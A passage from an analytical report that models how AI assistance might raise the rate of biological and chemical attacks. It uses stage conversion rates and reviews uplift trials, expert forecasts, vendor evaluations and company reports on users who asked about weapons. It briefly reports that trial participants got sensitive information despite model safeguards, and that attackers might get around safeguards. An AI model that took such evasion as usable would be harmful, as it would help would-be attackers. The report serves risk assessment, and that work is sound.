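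In a further scenario, AI also helps discover new viruses. Righetti raises the chance that a release causes an epidemic from 20% to 30%, and the average number of deaths from 2.5 million to 10 million. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only to 1.3%, but the median estimate of deaths rises to 52,000 a year, mostly because each epidemic kills more people on average.

### What the reviewers thought

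Righetti paid six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, to read a draft and make their own estimates.

| | Without AI | With laboratory and planning help |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| All 11 reviewers, median | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Six experts, median | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |

The experts expected the risk to triple, while Righetti expected it to rise sevenfold. They also expected the number of capable people to grow less than he did, from 75,000 to 350,000 rather than from 89,000 to 981,000. The medians come from widely differing estimates, and some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same input didn't overlap. One reviewer doubted that success in the laboratory is a good predictor of practical success, because a good scientist may be terrible at keeping a plot secret.

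The reviewers saw Righetti's numbers before giving their own, which probably pulled their answers towards his. The larger survey is a more independent check, since its 46 experts and 22 superforecasters hadn't seen them. Their median estimates rose from about 0.3% to about 2% in the most comparable scenario, though the respondents may also have counted laboratory accidents. This supports a rise of roughly the size Righetti estimated, but forecasters with no attacks to learn from could easily share the same errors.

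### Why uplift at one stage doesn't multiply through

If AI triples the share of people who pass the first stage, the number of attacks will usually increase less than threefold, because the people it helps will usually be less capable at the later stages than those who would have passed anyway.

In the earlier hypothetical population, 10% of actors pass each of three stages with probability 0.8, and the rest pass each with probability 0.1. Suppose AI raises the weaker group's chance of passing the first stage to 0.5 and changes nothing else.

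| Point reached | Able actors | Others, without AI | Others, with AI | Conversion rate without AI | Conversion rate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 900 | 900 | | |
| Passed first stage | 80 | 90 | 450 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Passed second stage | 64 | 9 | 45 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Passed third stage | 51.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.51 |

The first conversion rate triples to 0.53, but completed attacks rise by only 7%, from 52.1 to 55.7, because the conversion rates for the later stages fall. They fall because a larger share of the actors who reach those stages are now weak. An analyst who used the new first rate but kept the old later rates would predict about 162 attacks.

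Uplift does multiply through within the weaker group, whose completed attacks rise fivefold. But that group was responsible for less than 2% of attacks to begin with. In general:

new attack rate ÷ old attack rate = sum over groups of (share of current attacks × factor by which the group's attacks rise)

In this example that is 0.983 × 1 + 0.017 × 5 = 1.07. With Righetti's figures, attacks by PhDs double, those by science graduates rise 22-fold and those by others rise 20-fold. Weighted by each group's share of the baseline risk, these factors give the sevenfold rise in total risk. This is lower than his 11-fold rise in the number of capable people because PhDs account for most of the baseline risk and their attacks increase least.

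The formula also shows that modest help for able people can matter more than a large improvement for novices. If AI instead raised the able group's chance at the first stage from 0.8 to 0.9, attacks would rise by 12%, but a trial that tested only novices would not detect that improvement.

The result changes if AI helps the weaker group at several stages. Raising that group's chance of success to 0.5 at two stages increases total attacks by 41%, and doing so at all three increases them by 214%. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed similarly said that no single step blocks every attempt and that removing several barriers together does much more than removing one.

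### Shortening the chain

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to an AI model that designs proteins. They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that the model could make four of them easier, though they acknowledge that this judgment is subjective. They answer the objection that such tools add little to the risk with a mathematical argument from Sandberg and Nelson (2020). If the capability of potential attackers follows a power law, with many weak actors and a few strong ones, making several steps easier effectively shortens the sequence and raises the chance that somebody completes it.

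How much this matters depends on the number of weak actors. Suppose 100 able actors each have a 0.8 probability of passing each of seven steps, and AI makes success certain at four of those steps.

| Weak actors, who pass each step with probability 0.1 | Completed attacks, seven steps | Completed attacks, three steps | Share from weak actors, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 21 | 52 | 2% |
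| 1 million | 21 | 1,051 | 95% |

If there are 900 weak actors, the shorter chain mainly helps the strong ones, but if there are a million, attacks rise 50-fold and nearly all come from people who previously had almost no chance. The example exaggerates the effect because it treats a step that has become easier as certain to succeed. It also assumes that weak actors are as likely to try as strong ones, whereas Righetti thinks they are much less likely to.

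### A score that borrows its attempt rate

Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, tried to estimate casualties directly from an AI model's answers. They asked a freely available model with weakened safeguards for instructions and estimated the chance that each step was correct. They multiplied these chances together, then by the average casualties in past attacks with the same agent. To get an annual figure, they multiplied the result by 30, the number of mass murders in the United States in 2017.

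For sarin, the chance of success was 0.82% and the average past attack had 2,315 casualties. Multiplying the two gives a score of about 19 per attempt. The annual figure was 568 casualties for sarin and 17.5 for anthrax.

The attempt rate is the weakest part. Using it for sarin assumes that 30 people a year in one country would follow a chatbot's instructions for making a nerve agent. Binder's database records at most ten CBRN events of any kind worldwide in any year since 2017. Almost all mass murderers use weapons that are much easier to get, so their number is a poor guide to how many people would try to use sarin. Using the same 30 for both agents also counts each murderer twice if anyone adds the scores.

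The success rates are also uncertain. Two annotators with PhDs gave the anthrax instructions a 16.5% chance of working, 14 times the automated estimate of 1.18%. Using their figure would raise the annual total from 17.5 to about 245. The average death toll for sarin comes from five events that killed at least 1,875 people in total. Aum Shinrikyo's attacks killed only 21 people, so others, probably governments, must have caused most of the deaths. A lone novice would be unlikely to do as much harm.

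Kim and Potluri acknowledge that the scores are order-of-magnitude estimates and assume that correct information is enough to determine the risk. They argue that a score can still show whether a safeguard has made a model less dangerous. This use is more reasonable because the borrowed attempt rate cancels when comparing two versions of a model. But they don't subtract what somebody could achieve without AI, so a positive score doesn't measure uplift.

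### Separating the baseline from the change

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a procedure that avoids this last problem. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of passing each step, and the damage.
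3. Estimate these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of what AI can do, such as test scores.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if AI reached a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

The second step separates the number of people who make attempts from the number of attempts each person makes, which Righetti combines in his attempt rate. AI could double the number of attempts by attracting new people or by letting the same people try twice as often. These affect the risk differently, because new people may be less capable and a second attempt by the same person isn't independent of the first.

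The fifth step still depends on expert judgement, and so few people know both AI and the relevant field that Murray and colleagues are experimenting with language models as additional estimators. They developed the procedure mainly for cyberattacks, where analysts can compare predictions with actual losses and revise a model if, for example, it predicts a tenfold rise in damage that doesn't happen. Murray and colleagues note that the absence of recent biological attacks puts an upper limit on the risk of such attacks. That limit can't distinguish between most of the estimates in this section, but counts of attempts might, because Righetti's inputs imply that attempts would double from about 2.6 to 5.2 a year in his main AI scenario.

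In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) wanted a common limit that outsiders could check, because AI companies each define dangerous capabilities differently. For each route to an attack, they multiply attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, with and without AI, and take the difference. They also multiply by a factor for how the company releases the model, which is 1 for ordinary public access, lower for restricted access, and potentially higher if anyone can download and modify it.

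An analyst needs a separate release factor for each group of users to compare restrictions that affect different groups, because a single factor applies equally to all users. In Righetti's main scenario, about 88% of the added risk comes from people without a biology PhD. Blocking AI help only for those people would therefore remove most of the increase, while blocking it only for people with a biology PhD would remove about 12%.

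Anterola and colleagues propose a limit for cyberattacks but decline to set one for biological weapons, because they think the evidence is too thin. Righetti faced many of the same gaps in the evidence and filled them with judgement. His approach is reasonable for deciding whether a risk deserves attention. But his 90% range with AI runs from 0.15% to 12.75% a year, and a regulator could hardly enforce a limit based on a range that wide.

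According to Anterola and colleagues, existing tests of AI's effect concentrate on the early stages of an attack, where an attacker mainly needs information. Researchers haven't agreed on how to test its effect on the later stages, which depend more on physical work and hands-on skill. Without conversion rates for the later stages, an analyst can't tell whether a model that scores higher on a biology test would lead to more completed attacks or only to more people who fail at the next stage.

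## What trials and incident reports show about AI assistance at each stage

Researchers can ask volunteers to write an attack plan or make a harmless virus, but can't let them buy dangerous material, evade the police or release an agent. The evidence on AI assistance is therefore strongest for planning and parts of production, and very weak for the use of a weapon. AI companies have reported on users who asked about weapons, though nobody knows how many were serious.

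### Written attack plans

RAND, a US research organisation, ran an early trial with models from the summer of 2023. Fifteen teams planned biological attacks, some with only the internet and others with an AI model as well. RAND found no significant difference in viability between the two groups' plans, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). A trial with fifteen teams could detect only a large effect, and the models are long out of date.

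Gupta and colleagues ran a larger trial of an unreleased Amazon model. They asked 527 people with little or no relevant training to plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. One group used AI from the start and another used only the internet. A third group worked without AI on the first day, then used it to revise its plans on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

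The researchers counted uplift as material only if AI raised a score significantly and by at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and a repeat of the test showed no material uplift.

This standard can miss important changes when the starting probability is low. If AI raised a plan's chance of success from 3.5% to 7%, the expected number of attacks would double, but the researchers would still have called the change immaterial. Their negative result for biological weapons therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference.

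The experts also estimated how likely the AI-assisted plans were to work. The table gives the lowest of their average estimates.

| Weapon | Chance of delivering the weapon | Chance of at least 100 casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 11% | 11% |
| Biological | 7% | 2.6% |
| Radiological | 23% | 21% |

The equal figures for chemical weapon delivery and mass casualties imply that almost every weapon delivered would cause mass casualties. When Gupta and colleagues compared the estimates with historical attempts, the estimates for chemical plans were below the historical rate for delivery but above the one for mass casualties. The experts therefore seem to have assumed that a larger share of delivered weapons would cause mass casualties than the record supports, although the two figures may come from different panels.

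A better plan could help at any stage from acquisition to use. But Gupta and colleagues gave participants an agent, a target and a budget, so the trial doesn't show whether AI would help somebody make those choices. Nobody carried out the plans, so the success rates are only experts' estimates.

### Biology questions and written protocols

AI makes a bigger difference in tests of biological knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult questions and computing tasks, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63–6.87), and outscored experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

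These results are relevant to production, which requires some of the same knowledge. But an analyst can't multiply the conversion rate for production by 4.16, since a rate of 30% would become 125%. The participants also only had to find the right answer, whereas a weapon maker has to carry out the work as well.

Anthropic has tested whether AI helps people write laboratory protocols. *Section 2*, a summary of evaluations of its April 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports an average score of 0.27 without AI and 0.68 with the model's best-performing setup. Participants using Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures per protocol, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6.

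If a single critical failure ruins a protocol and failures occur independently, the share of protocols with no critical failures would be about e^−6.6 = 0.14% with the older model and e^−4.3 = 1.4% with the newer one. The average number of failures fell by a third, from 6.6 to 4.3, but the share of usable protocols would have risen tenfold. A ratio of scores can therefore understate the change in a conversion rate as well as overstate it.

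### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on production comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

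Hong and colleagues registered the design in advance and hid each participant's group from the people assessing the results. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
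| Typical task, estimated from all the data | | | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |
| Specialists' forecast for the core tasks | 27% | 12% | 2.25 |

The trial found no clear evidence that AI helped people complete the whole sequence, but with only nine successes it could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Based on the raw counts, the 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. The upper end of that interval is below the ten-point gain in Righetti's main scenario, at least for these models and participants.

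The AI group did get further. A larger share of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. With more time, more of them might have finished. Eight weeks is short for a novice, and the survey behind Righetti's estimates implied that most successes would come from people who kept going for at least six months.

Several other features of the trial limit what it shows about a real attempt:

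- **Equipment.** Participants had a working laboratory and all the materials they needed. This probably raised success in both groups, and the trial couldn't measure whether AI helps people set up a laboratory.
- **Separate tasks.** Participants didn't have to combine their results into one continuous process, and some tasks were simpler than the real work.
- **Outside help.** They couldn't ask other people for advice or study at home, although a real attacker could.
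- **Safeguards.** The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests. A member of the public might have received less help.

Specialists and superforecasters had forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, so they overestimated both the success rate and the benefit of AI. This is a reason to be cautious about expert estimates for stages that nobody can test, though one trial with so few successes can't show how much to adjust them.

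In a 2025 RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey argued that hands-on knowledge is a weaker barrier than many analysts assume. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites evidence that AI models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. That evidence doesn't show that a novice could follow the guidance, but Hong and colleagues' results partly support Brent and McKelvey's argument. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor.

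Far fewer participants completed the later tasks. In one of them, AI often gave incorrect designs and recommended the wrong materials. A better model could correct these errors of knowledge, so the result for mid-2025 models may be a poor guide to models from late 2026, even if hands-on skill remains just as hard to acquire.

### Evaluations of models from late 2026

Anthropic now treats its strongest models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It first took such precautions with Claude Opus 4, when it could no longer confidently rule out this kind of help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, makes the same assumption about known weapons but not about new ones. The assumption is a cautious basis for choosing safeguards, but analysts can't derive a conversion rate from it.

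Anthropic asked experts to develop catastrophic scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. No expert compared it to a world-leading specialist. Reviewers also found guessed figures and large errors of scale, which people with relevant knowledge were more likely to catch.

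These ratings mostly concern help for people who are already capable, so they can't replace a trial with novices. They still matter for estimating the attack rate, because modest help for capable people can add more attacks than much greater help for novices.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from a later exercise in which 16 participants had 16 hours to work with Claude Mythos 5.2 on a scenario involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

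Thirteen of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model. Their answers are about speed, and don't show that they could never have done the work without it. Speed matters because many would-be attackers give up early, but finishing an unworkable plan sooner doesn't bring anyone closer to a weapon. Mowshowitz accepts that this model probably didn't cross an important threshold, but he isn't convinced that the method will give advance warning of a sudden improvement.

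Most people can't use these models in the form that Anthropic tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the company offers the same underlying model to the public as Fable, with stronger biology safeguards, and lets vetted organisations apply to use Mythos. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that an earlier version, Fable 5, passed questions about virology and toxicology to a weaker model. An analyst therefore has to estimate how often an attacker could get around the safeguards, obtain approved access or use another company's model.

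MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, calls for more evaluations with human participants and for independent risk assessments. This is reasonable, because none of the late-2026 results gives the share of novices who could make a weapon with and without the model. Anthropic says it may skip time-consuming work such as uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. This saves effort, but several small improvements could add up to a large one that no trial has measured.

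### Acquisition, use and mass casualties

Researchers have some indirect evidence about acquisition. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design genetic material that would pass a supplier's safety screening and still work. The model met all the test's criteria for one of ten pathogens. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents did better than the median expert on a similar task. Neither result shows whether a real supplier would fill an order for such material. Anthropic plans to drop its test, partly because it doubts that a good score means the design would work.

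| Stage | Main evidence on AI assistance | Rate it could inform | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Judgement from past plots | Attempt rate | Whether AI attracts people who would not otherwise try |
| Acquisition | Written plans and screening tests | P(acquisition, given intent) | Real purchases and checks on buyers |
| Production | Laboratory trial and written protocols | P(production, given acquisition) | Setting up a laboratory and completing the whole process |
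| Use | Expert ratings of plans | P(use, given production) | Any test of delivery or of evading the police |
| Mass casualties | Expert ratings of plans | P(mass casualties, given use) | Any observed effect of AI on the number of people harmed |

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, cite documented plots in which people used AI. They judge that AI planning help will probably raise both the attempt rate and the success rate of terrorist attacks. They are less confident that it will make attacks more severe, because physical barriers to carrying them out remain. They estimate the direction of each change but not its size, so their work doesn't provide the multipliers that a model like Righetti's needs.

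Without measurements of AI's effect on the use stage, an analyst can calculate the attack rate first with no effect at that stage and then with a range of possible effects. Applying the uplift from the laboratory trial to use would be a mistake, because someone who has learned to grow cells has not necessarily learned to keep a plot secret or deliver a weapon.

### Users who ask about weapons

Reports from AI companies could reveal attempts before anyone buys material or the police get involved. In the summer of 2025, hundreds of people worldwide asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). OpenAI said most of the questions were about poisons.

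*챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술* (이, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times, reports that some of ChatGPT's answers were detailed enough for a person with high-school knowledge to follow. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous. Detailed answers alone don't show uplift, so researchers would need to compare what people achieve with each source to settle the disagreement.

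Most of these users' questions shouldn't count as precursor events. People can ask the same question out of curiosity or for fiction or research, so asking it doesn't even establish intent. It is similar to the discovery of a weapons manual, which START would call a proto-plot. An analyst could count a user who also names a victim or describes a purchase, if other evidence confirms what the user said.

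In September 2026, Anthropic reported on a different group of users. It blocked several accounts and identified about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity over 30 days (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). Anthropic described the people in its five case studies as working scientists and couldn't tell whether they intended harm. If any of them worked for a government weapons programme, their efforts would belong in an estimate of state attacks, because START excludes state-directed operations.

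Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI didn't say how many involved CBRN weapons. The Electronic Times article reports that in the cases from 2025, the company suspended the accounts but did not notify investigators. If OpenAI now refers similar cases to the police, referrals could rise sharply even if users' behavior stays the same.

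### Turning reports into rates

To estimate an attempt rate, an analyst first needs to know how many separate people and efforts the reports describe. One person may open several accounts or use several companies' models. Counting each account as a separate attempt would be the same mistake as counting each of Aum Shinrikyo's releases as an independent attack.

The length of each effort matters too. Anthropic's 35 efforts in 30 days might seem to imply about 420 a year. But a 30-day search also finds efforts that started earlier. If each effort lasts a year, 35 in one month implies only about 32 new ones a year:

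new efforts per month = efforts seen ÷ (average duration + length of search) = 35 ÷ (12 + 1) ≈ 2.7

If each lasts only a month, the same count implies about 210 a year. Even the lower figure is more than three times the most events Binder records in any year since 2017. Many of the 35 may therefore be legitimate research, although Binder's database could also be missing secret efforts.

We also need to know what share of flagged users are serious. Suppose a service has a billion users, of whom 100 are planning an attack, and its monitoring system flags 90% of the plotters and one in a million of everyone else. It will flag 90 plotters and about 1,000 harmless users, so about 8% of the flagged users are plotters. A small change in the false-alarm rate could double the number of reports with no change in the number of plotters.

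The analyst calculates the rate of attempts per user by dividing the estimated number of real attempts by the number of users multiplied by the years of observation. The analyst can then compare this rate between services or over time. The attack formula uses only the total number of attempts per year, including those by people who don't use AI.

The conversion rate is the share of confirmed plotters at a given stage who reach the next one within a fixed period. Police could help analysts measure it by telling companies what became of their referrals. Without this follow-up, a company can't tell whether a banned user gave up or switched to another model, so the analyst should treat the case as unfinished.

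Estimating uplift from real cases also requires comparing them with plotters who didn't use AI. If half of all adults use chatbots, about half of plotters will probably have used one even if it gave them no useful help. A rise in AI-assisted plots could therefore reflect the growing use of AI. Comparing how often plotters with and without AI pass the same stage would be more informative, but the two groups might differ in age, education or persistence.

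Police records could help estimate how many plotters AI companies miss. If police found 20 plotters on a service without the company's help, and the company had already flagged five of them, that would suggest its monitoring catches about 25% of plotters on the service. That estimate would be too high if careless plotters were easier for both the police and the company to catch.
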